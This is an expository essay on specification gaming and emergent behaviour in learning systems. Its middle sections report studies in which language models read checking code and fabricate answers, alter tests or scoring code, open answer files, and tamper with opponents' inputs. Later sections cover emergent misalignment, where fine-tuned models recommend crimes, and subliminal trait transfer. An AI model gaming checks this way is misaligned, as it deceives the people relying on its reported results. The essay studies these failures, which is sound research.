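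The designers therefore need to know when to stop, and they can't learn this from the proxy score or from the training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce. *EvalStop* (2026) points out that the loss keeps falling or stays level in both good and bad runs, so it recommends using separate evaluations to decide when to stop. In its experiments, evaluating after every 5 percent of the run saved 24 percent of the planned computing, because bad runs ended sooner, while evaluating after every 30 percent saved less than 1 percent. Wiener's designer, who had an off switch but didn't know when to press it, would have needed a similar way to decide.

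A separate evaluation is an imperfect verifier. Designers can use it to recognise a good system that they couldn't write themselves, and they keep the version that passes. But if they evaluate a hundred versions on the same small set of questions and keep the one with the best score, they are partly selecting for luck.

### Love letters and an oracle

In 1952 Christopher Strachey, a programmer who worked with Turing, wrote a program that produced love letters on the Manchester computer. Each letter had a two-word greeting, five sentences, a closing and the signature "M.U.C." For each sentence, the program chose at random between two patterns and filled the gaps with words from lists Strachey had compiled from *Roget's Thesaurus*. One letter includes the sentences "You are my avid fellow feeling" and "My liking yearns for your heart."

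Strachey never wrote those sentences, but he made sure that the program would produce something like them. One of his patterns has gaps for three adjectives or adverbs, two nouns and a verb. If each list had only 20 words, that pattern alone would give 64 million sentences, all grammatical and nearly all affectionate. The list of all strings contains the same sentences among an overwhelming amount of gibberish. Strachey's patterns and word lists excluded the gibberish before the program made its first random choice, so little was left to chance. He called the method "a rather simple trick", though he thought that such tricks could have quite unexpected results.

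The American programmer Terry Davis left more to chance. He spent ten years writing TempleOS, an operating system he believed to be God's temple, and included an oracle through which he thought God could speak. In one version, according to Vice's *God's Lonely Programmer*, the player climbs Mount Horeb to the burning bush and presses the spacebar, which stops a timer on the screen. TechRepublic's *TempleOS* (2014) also describes a "high-speed stopwatch" linked to a list of words. According to *What is GodSays/GodSpeak*, an enthusiast's guide by dvartic, the system reads a stopwatch in the microsecond range each time the user presses a button, and one of its generators picks from 7,570 common English words. Other generators pick a Bible passage or make up a song or a drawing.

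The three accounts agree that the chance comes from when the user presses the button. A stopwatch that counts in microseconds goes through 7,570 values in less than eight thousandths of a second, so nobody could aim for a particular word. The user causes the result but has no more control over it than someone throwing a die. Davis chose the words but not their order, and he left out the sentence patterns that made Strachey's letters readable.

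Davis also let users decide when to stop. Mynors notes in *Terry and his Temple* that a keyboard shortcut calls up the oracle from anywhere in the system, so anyone who doesn't like an answer can immediately ask for another. According to dvartic, Davis looked for connections in the output much as people see pictures in ink blots. If one word in a hundred seems to fit the user's question, someone who presses the button a hundred times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one that fits, and will probably stop when one does.

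## Specification gaming: when the machine does what was said and not what was meant

Designers who keep whichever version of a system scores best will get one that is good at scoring, which may not be what they wanted. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players try to finish ahead of the other boats, but the game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used these points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. As Dharna and colleagues recount, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its turns to hit them just after they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20 percent more on average than human players.

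People often respond to such stories by saying that the machine only did what it was told. This is the oldest view of computers, and it is hard to deny here. It is less clear whether we can conclude from it who was the source of the circling.

The researchers wanted the program to race well, but they measured its score. In ordinary play the two go together, because a boat that makes progress also passes more targets. Training uses only the score, however, so once the program happens on a way to earn more points without making progress, training strengthens that behaviour. With a slightly different layout of targets, or no lagoon, the program would probably never have learned to go in circles. Someone checking the scoring rule would therefore have needed to study the course as well to find the problem.

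Designers use stand-ins like this because the real goal is often useless for training. In NetHack, a game set in a dungeon full of monsters, winning is so rare that a program rewarded only for winning would almost never get a reward to learn from. Researchers usually reward it for the game's score instead. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs didn't try to win and stayed near the top of the dungeon, killing monsters.

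### When one score misleads about another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They call a system's rule for choosing its actions a policy. Suppose J₁(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) is the total under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are two available policies, π and π′, such that

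J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from π to π′ raises the score under the first reward function but lowers it under the second. If no two policies do this, the reward functions are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, but the reward may not cover all of them. Three of the robot's possible policies are enough to show the difference this makes:

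| What the robot cleans | Value to the owner | Reward for the attic only | Reward for the attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| All three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If the reward covers only the attic, switching from the second policy to the first raises the robot's reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the value to the owner from 2 to 1, so the reward is hackable. If the reward covers the attic and bedroom, a higher reward never comes with a lower value to the owner, either for these three policies or for all eight combinations of rooms. This guarantee is modest, because the robot still has no reason to clean the kitchen.

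Even this guarantee fails if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, it earns a reward of 0.5, and its work is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it cleaned only the attic, it would earn a higher reward (1), but its work would be worth less to the owner (also 1).

The main theorem is that, when a system can choose from all possible policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same score. A stand-in for the real goal is therefore hackable unless it is perfect or useless. The same is true if we consider only policies that come close to the highest possible reward. But if the system is limited to a finite list of policies, there is always some imperfect but informative reward that is unhackable.

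Skalse and colleagues stress that the theorem does not show that hacking will happen. A program learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change by accident, but the reward is hackable if any possible policy would do that and leave the dishes dirty. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition of hacking should also exclude rewards that were never reasonable stand-ins for the goal, and specify how badly a system must do before its behaviour counts as hacking. In one experiment that Skalse and colleagues cite, researchers deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings, and hacking occurred in five.

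The theorem matters to the dispute about where results come from because it makes carelessness a poor explanation for unintended ones. Even a careful designer will nearly always state an objective that permits something she would reject.

### Flawed objectives and flawed environments

Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases in which the reward was wrong from cases in which the environment allowed something it shouldn't have. Both kinds occurred in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a project in which each learning agent controls one soldier or vehicle in a battle from the video game StarCraft II.

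Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the project, said that to help the agents learn, his team rewarded them for any damage they did to the enemy's health or shields. But one of the game's alien races has shields that recover over time. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again. This earned more reward than winning the battle quickly.

Jakob Foerster, who also worked on LOLA, described what happened when the agents received no such intermediate rewards. Their results kept improving, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run outside the area where the simulator let them control their units. There, StarCraft's built-in program took over, and it played fairly well. The reward was sound in this case, because the agents' side really was winning.

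The researchers closed this loophole by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that if they had instead penalised the agents for leaving, the same behaviour would have counted as a fault in the reward. Whether the fault lies in the reward or the simulator therefore depends partly on how someone chooses to fix it. Either way, both were part of the specification.

A physical environment can contain things that nobody specified. In 2002 Bird and Layzell used artificial evolution, which varies designs at random and keeps the best, to configure a circuit of real transistors. They wanted a steady wave of 25,000 cycles a second, and they had left out capacitors, which normally set the timing. Circuits earned points for any output, and more for the right frequency and for a steady rhythm over samples lasting two thousandths of a second. One circuit scored almost perfectly,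 but an oscilloscope showed its frequency jumping about.

The circuit turned out to be a radio. It used the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. The signals were steady enough over such short samples to score well. Bird and Layzell had not made those computers part of the experiment. The computers' signals, like the throws of a die, are an exception to Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine which has not been put in. They are a more serious one, because they supplied the output that the circuit was supposed to generate itself.

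In other cases, the procedure that checks for success is at fault. One NetHack task is to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent that passed the check 40 percent of the time, far more often than anyone expected, without ever leaving the first level. The agent hunted for a creature called the yellow mould and ate it, which causes hallucinations in the game that make every monster's appearance keep changing at random. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the checking program counted the task as complete.

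Earlier methods had not found this trick. The researchers suspected that their method found it because it explored more thoroughly, guided by a language model's judgement of what looked like progress. If they are right, a reward that has caused no trouble with weak systems may still fail with stronger ones.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects earlier stories of this kind from artificial evolution. One concerns GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by trying out changes and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort, and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each version's output with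 correct answers stored in files. One version deleted the files, and after that it and all its rivals got perfect scores. When the researchers limited how much processor time a version could use, GenProg produced programs that stayed within the limit by sleeping for ever.

### How often it happens

The two collections show that specification gaming can occur in many kinds of system, but they don't show how often it does. Lehman and colleagues used mailing lists to ask for anecdotes and chose 32 from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues present 26, of which 16 are new accounts by the researchers involved and the rest come from publications and interviews. First-hand accounts reduce the risk that a story was embellished as it was retold. But both groups were looking for surprises, and nobody collected the training runs in which nothing odd happened.

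*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured how often language models game specifications when they have the opportunity. In each of its eight settings, three of which involve code, a model could score well by doing something its users or developers did not want. In one, the model has to complete several small tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. The model also learns that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then made up a summary of an article it had never seen. In another setting, a customer-service model is supposed to give every customer a link for rating its performance. The researchers measured how much more often it withheld the link from rude customers than from friendly ones.

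Every leading model in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. Newer models had come out by the time the study appeared.

The study also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The rate of gaming was 32 to 170 percent higher after this training; a 170 percent increase would raise a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine whether companies' leading models were repeating tricks that had earned rewards in training, because they had no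 access to that training.

Longer reasoning had a weaker effect. All six models tested at different levels of effort gamed more at the high level than at the low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Instructions helped more. When the prompt said that the model could skip a task it couldn't do, the gaming rate in the empty-file setting fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent. Forbidding the particular shortcut also reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, but a designer can only forbid a shortcut she knows about.

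Deciding whether a model has cheated usually takes a human reader or another model, and either can be wrong. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided this by planting opportunities to cheat in 21 text games, so that software could record whenever a model took one. They call the result Hack-Verifiable TextArena. Twelve models played each game in sets of three, and a set counted if the model cheated at least once:

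| Planted opportunity | Average rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A file containing the answer | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| A bug that lets a player break the rules | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| A file containing the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
| A file that adds text to what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

The overall average was 17.2 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs less than any other model but tampered far more than any other with what its opponents saw, so a model's behavior with one kind of opportunity is a poor guide to its behavior with another.

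In separate tests with five models, cheating increased as the games got harder. Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, though the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under that pressure.

These rates depend on what counts as cheating. The software counted a model as cheating as soon as it opened the answer file, even though the instructions did not forbid looking at other files. One bug lets a player put a larger disk on a smaller one in the Tower of Hanoi, which a weak player might do by mistake. Roth and colleagues accept that some of what they recorded may have been curiosity or error. Their games also contain more temptations than ordinary work does, so we should not expect models to cheat in 17 percent of everyday tasks.

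METR, a nonprofit group that evaluates AI systems, saw the same behaviour without planting anything. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that altered the tests or the scoring code, or found the answers that METR used to check their work. According to Roth and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 did this in 30 percent of its runs on one set of AI research tasks. METR had tried its tasks on people and AI systems to make sure the instructions were clear, so misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. The models also showed awareness that users did not want this behaviour, and disavowed it when METR asked.

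Cheating can also make a model's capability impossible to measure. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) reports, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model breaks the rules. This gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. The three figures differed only in how METR counted the cheating, and it did not consider any of them robust.

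### Allowed by the specification, contrary to the intention

Samuel and Wiener would each find support in these cases. The boat circled because of rewards that people had chosen, as Samuel would have expected, but circling was not what those people wanted, much like the granted wishes in Wiener's stories about literal-minded magic. Both would be right, since Samuel's claim is about the specification and Wiener's is about the intention. The remark that a machine "only did what it was told" accurately describes the specification, but people often use it as if it also identified the source of the behavior.

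That doesn't make the designers the source, just as stating the axioms didn't make Euclid the source of every theorem that follows from them. The machine is more like a clever accountant who finds a loophole that lawmakers left in the tax code. Lehman and colleagues make a similar comparison to lawyers, whom we often call creative for finding gaps in the law.

The comparison with the accountant gives the program too much credit, however. The accountant has some idea of what the lawmakers wanted and can see where their words fall short. The CoastRunners program had only points to go on, so it had no way to detect a gap between the scoring and what its designers wanted. It found the lagoon more as water finds a crack in a roof, although, unlike water, it learned to time its turns. Even so, it seems better to say that nobody originated the circling than to credit the program merely because the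 designers can't take credit for it.

For language models, even the claim that they did what they were told is doubtful. The model that invented a summary had instructions in English to complete the tasks in the files, and a description of a check that an invented answer would pass. No reasonable reader would take the instructions as a request to invent a summary. The model therefore did not do as it was told in the everyday sense, although its behaviour still came from the specification in the wide sense, which includes all its training.

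### Whether it matters that the system knows

The difference between the boat and METR's models is like the difference between a person misunderstanding an instruction and disobeying it. The boat had no information about what its designers wanted beyond the points, while METR's models could describe what their users wanted and departed from it anyway.

One reason to think the difference matters for machines too is that the remedies differ. The researchers could have fixed the boat's behaviour by rewarding progress in the race. If a model can already describe what its users want, describing it again may not help. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, includes a comparison of prompts. A model gamed the task 80 percent of the time with the original wording, and 95 percent of the time when asked to use only methods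 that the task's designer probably intended. A single comparison cannot show that the request made things worse, but the request clearly didn't solve the problem.

On the other hand, a model may state an intention that played no part in what it did. It has learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of which treats cheating as wrong, so it may disavow a trick when asked, whatever led to the trick. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they found that, after reinforcement learning, models more often remarked that they could get a high score without knowing what the missing task was. The researchers could not tell whether the models had begun to take this into account or had only begun to mention it.

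Roth and colleagues give two reasons to think that much of the cheating in their games was deliberate. In some of the models' written reasoning, the model acknowledges the rules and dismisses the legitimate ways of playing before it cheats. And in a series of ten word games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again. The written reasoning is better evidence, because a model that has found the answer file still has that discovery in its context in the next game and may return to the file simply because opening it worked.

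A story from Lehman and colleagues shows how closely behaviour can resemble deceit without any knowledge of what people want. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms got faster anyway, because they had evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop copying themselves in response. This took no knowledge of Ofria or his plans, since he had removed the organisms that were fast during the test and left those that were fast only at other times.

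A better test is to change what people say they want and see whether the behaviour changes. By that test, current language models differ from the boat and from Ofria's organisms. An instruction in English would have had no effect on the boat. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular shortcut, gaming fell almost to zero in a setting where the model had to record sales honestly despite missing its quota. But the same kind of instruction made much less difference in the coding settings, where reinforcement learning had increased gaming the most. So what people say they want affects how such a model behaves, but other influences can outweigh it.

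That is enough to call it a different kind of failure, because the model received the intention and did not act on it. It does not show that the model chose to cheat in a sense that would earn it blame, or credit for ingenuity. It also does not excuse the people who trained the model, since they also chose the training that failed to make it follow their instructions.

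## Emergent behaviour in learning systems

A model that cheats on a test still raises its score, but learning systems also develop abilities and habits that nobody set out to teach. Some of these appear only when a system is large enough or has trained for long enough. Researchers call them emergent. The word suggests that they were unpredictable, though often we know only that nobody predicted them.

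### What scaling laws predict

A language model spends most of its training learning to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. Its loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and if p is 0.8 the loss is 0.22. Developers can forecast the average loss of a model before they build it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the formula that most of them use:

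L(N, D) = e + a/N^α + b/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to the results of smaller models. The constant e is the loss that would remain however large the model became, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If α is 0.3, for example, making the model ten times larger halves the second term.

The formula predicts a model's average loss but not its particular abilities. Very few tokens in ordinary text are the answers to sums, so a model could learn to add with hardly any effect on its average loss. Two models with the same loss could also differ in what they do well, particularly if they learned from different text.

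### The dispute over sudden abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

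Experts could misjudge an ability even after testing for it. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or its training objective might be the cause. Google's 540-billion-parameter model, PaLM, later scored above chance without the major design changes that GPT-3's developers had suggested.

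In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰:

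| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As accuracy per token rises from 0.80 to 0.95, success on the whole answer rises from about 11 percent to 60 percent. Someone who looks only at whole-answer success sees an ability appear suddenly, even though accuracy per token improves steadily.

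Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that mistakes are not independent, but GPT-3's arithmetic results roughly followed this pattern. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used more test questions, even the smallest models got some whole answers right. They also found that over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, depended on one of two all-or-nothing scores.

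Wei and colleagues had thought this explanation incomplete, because jumps also occurred on tests where the model only had to choose among a few answers. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that these jumps disappeared too, at least for LaMDA, under a score that reflects how much probability the model gave to the right choice. But *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used the same kind of score on two sets of exam questions and still found that performance began to improve only when the training loss fell below a certain level.

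The ability to add is just as real under a different score, since someone who wants the answer to a sum needs all the digits, but it is easier to predict. A designer who could tell from smaller models that accuracy per token would reach 0.95 could work out the 60 percent before building the larger model. The ability would still be emergent by the 2022 definition, because the smaller models lack it, but it would be predictable.

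### The part that luck plays

Such forecasts often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found that performance followed the training loss smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The trend on the same test could also differ between studies. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, improved steadily in one study but went up and down in another that used the same training text. Lourie and colleagues drew on only two projects, and they think better methods may make prediction more reliable.

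Both sides in the original dispute had mostly compared one model of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small models from hundreds of different seeds, with the same data and settings. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits, then had to add 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do it and one that mostly couldn't. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring had not created them.

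As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually. Someone who trains a single model at each size may therefore see a sudden jump even though only the odds of success have changed. Each side is partly right. An individual model either learns the skill or fails to, but the size at which it succeeds depends partly on luck and is a poor guide to the smallest size that could have succeeded.

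Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model when it starts to succeed at a task. They used copies of the Pythia models saved during training. Pythia is a family of open models with ten seeds at each size. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next, at a point that varied from seed to seed, though in some of the smaller models it never rose.

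The jump coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model uses. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from just after the jump and imposed them on the copy of the model from just before it. The earlier copy could then do most of what the later one could. Although the ability had appeared suddenly and at random, people could find its cause.

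Under some conditions, loss is a good guide to a model's abilities. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), recent work shows that models with the same loss have much the same abilities if they learned from the same data, even when they differ in size and design. A developer who keeps the data fixed can therefore use a scaling law to forecast the loss, and use the loss to forecast some abilities.

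### Grokking: unforeseen and then explained

Grokking is a sudden improvement that comes long after a network has memorised its training examples. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) credits its discovery to a 2022 paper by Power and colleagues. The usual task is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours numbered from 0, 100 + 50 is 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, possible sums. In a typical experiment, such as the one in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), researchers train the network on 30 percent of them and test it on the rest. The network soon gets all the training sums right while failing on the others. Much later, with no change in the data or the objective, it starts getting the others right too.

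Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. It turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the method, which goes roughly like this for numbers a and b:

1. The network uses a few frequencies, each of the form ω = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. For each one it finds the sine and cosine of ωa and ωb.
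2. It combines them to get the sine and cosine of ω(a + b), using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(ω(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.
4. It adds the scores from all the frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

One frequency would not separate the answers well. In the example above, the wrong answer 38 scores 0.998 with k = 1, almost as much as 37. With k = 30 it scores about −0.1, so the two scores together clearly separate it from 37.

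The trigonometry was centuries old, but nobody had put it into the network or expected to find it there. Nanda and colleagues also showed that the improvement was less sudden than it looked. The network first memorises the answers to the sums, then gradually builds the trigonometric method, and finally discards the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the parts of the network responsible for the improvement were in place before the test results jumped, but the memorised answers had been interfering with them.

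Researchers took longer to explain how a network does modular multiplication, and its method looked messy. *The Discrete-Log Clock* reports that they had been analysing it with mathematics suited to addition. The right tools showed that the network converts multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 as 3⁵, which is 5.

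Grokking was therefore as unforeseen as anything in this field, and people can now explain it about as fully as Bloch's crash. But researchers found the explanation by studying a finished network, so it does not show that anyone could have derived the trigonometric method beforehand from the training set-up alone.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found, by accident, that training a model to write insecure code could change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. They took GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that already behaved well, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the model then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when people asked it about other things. It gave misaligned answers 20 percent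 of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a set of 48 that the researchers had registered in advance.

Two control experiments narrowed down the cause. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so training on code was not enough by itself. In the other control, the model trained on the same flawed code, but the user said it was for a course on computer security. The misalignment largely disappeared, although the training answers were almost identical. The misalignment apparently depended on what the flawed code implied about whoever was supplying it.

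Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning had a similar effect, even though a reward conveys far less information than a written example. About 200 examples of good behaviour were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by insecure code.

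Other attempts have had mixed results. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, and in most cases stopping the training early avoided it. In Nadaf's own experiments with a smaller model, the security-course version produced at least as much misalignment as the plain insecure code, the opposite of what Betley and colleagues had found. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) at first thought 40 good examples could cure a model and protect it against further bad training, but the protection disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

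There is also some doubt about what the percentages measure. Another model usually judges the answers, and researchers choose the threshold at which an answer counts as misaligned. *Position* (2026) reports that training on harmless but odd aesthetic preferences produced a misalignment rate of 5.88 percent, comparable to published rates for some harmful datasets. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in quite different ways. Several laboratories have reproduced the basic effect, but a single rate does not describe it well.

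### Two explanations of the misalignment

One explanation is that models learn to imitate many kinds of character from the text they first train on, and that later training on bad examples leads them to imitate the villains. Wang and colleagues used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into about 2.1 million features. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful schemes.

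Nadaf identified a related structure in a model before any bad training. Blocking that structure during training cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 percent to zero, while blocking a random structure of the same size had no effect. But blocking the identified structure also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment does not show that one can prevent the broad misalignment while keeping the narrow behaviour.

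Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the model generalises from its training examples in the ordinary way, so that the effect is strongest on questions that resemble them, and does not switch to an evil character. They used the original model's activity, before the harmful training, to measure how close each test question was to the training examples. Closer questions got more harmful answers after the training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such pattern. The form of the examples also mattered, as bad medical advice caused much less misalignment when the researchers rewrote it as computer code.

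These results count against a complete change of character, but they are compatible with a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which a villainous character becomes more likely to appear the more a question resembles the bad examples. Either way, the misalignment is partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that they could use a model's internal activity before the harmful training to predict how well it would behave on different questions afterwards.

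### Subliminal learning

A person could recognise the examples that lead to emergent misalignment as bad, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues described an effect in which nobody could find anything wrong with the examples. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that needs less computation, and describes the original experiment. Researchers instruct a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, then have it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They train a student model on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers "cat", though cats appear nowhere in its training examples.

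The main condition is that teacher and student start from the same initial parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that paraphrasing the data or shuffling the numbers in each answer destroys the effect. These findings suggest that the numbers contain traces of one network's quirks, which only a network with almost the same parameters can pick up, rather than a hidden message about cats that any reader could in principle decode.

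Cloud and colleagues also gave a proof, which *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) interprets as a result about the student's first step. In a simple version, teacher and student both start with parameters θ₀, and the teacher's then change by a small amount δ. Let J describe how the outputs respond to small changes in the parameters, so that the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jδ. One training step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's parameters by

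Δθ = ηJᵀJδ

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is δ·Δθ = η|Jδ|². That can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the teacher's change has any effect on the outputs in the training data. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the outputs are about. If the student had started elsewhere, its J would be different and the argument would fail.

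The proof does not cover later steps, which start from different parameters. It also does not apply directly to a teacher that only received an instruction, because an instruction leaves the parameters unchanged. So the proof makes the effect much less surprising, but it does not predict which traits will pass to a student. In practice, preferences for some animals pass much more readily than preferences for others.

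### Which cases are weakly emergent

Bedau's test for weak emergence is whether people can derive a pattern only by simulating it, which for a learning system means training it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) applies this idea to neural networks in general, but the answer differs between cases and even between parts of one case:

| Behaviour | What people can now work out | What they still learn only by training |
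|---|---|---|
| Long sums | The success rate, given the accuracy per token | Which seeds will learn to do them |
| Grokking | How the finished network gets its answers | When a new run will improve |
| Emergent misalignment | Roughly which questions will bring it out | How often a new model will misbehave |
| Subliminal learning | Why a shared starting point matters | Which traits will pass, and how strongly |

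Only the entries in the last column are candidates for weak emergence and, as with Rule 30, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) uses a different standard, taken from the study of complex systems, in which emergence involves a reorganisation that allows a new and often shorter description. This description leaves out microscopic details but can still be used to make predictions. A finished network that adds by rotating around a circle seems to meet this standard very well, because that description replaces thousands of parameters. By Bedau's definition, having such a description counts against emergence, because anyone who has it can predict the network's answers without running it. Two people can therefore agree on everything that happens in the network and still disagree about whether grokking is emergent.

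### What would count as a forecast

Explaining a behaviour afterwards is easier than forecasting it. Wei and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the tasks language models could not yet do were the best candidates for future emergence. That was sensible, but they did not predict any particular ability or date. Li and colleagues' correlation is closer to a forecast because they measured the distances before the model's harmful training. Even so, they already knew that such training causes misalignment, and they took their headline figures from whichever layer of each network gave the best correlation.

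Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, proposes stricter requirements. A forecaster must say in advance when an ability will appear and give a margin of error. The method must not predict the ability in runs where it never appears, and it must work on new runs once every detail has been fixed.

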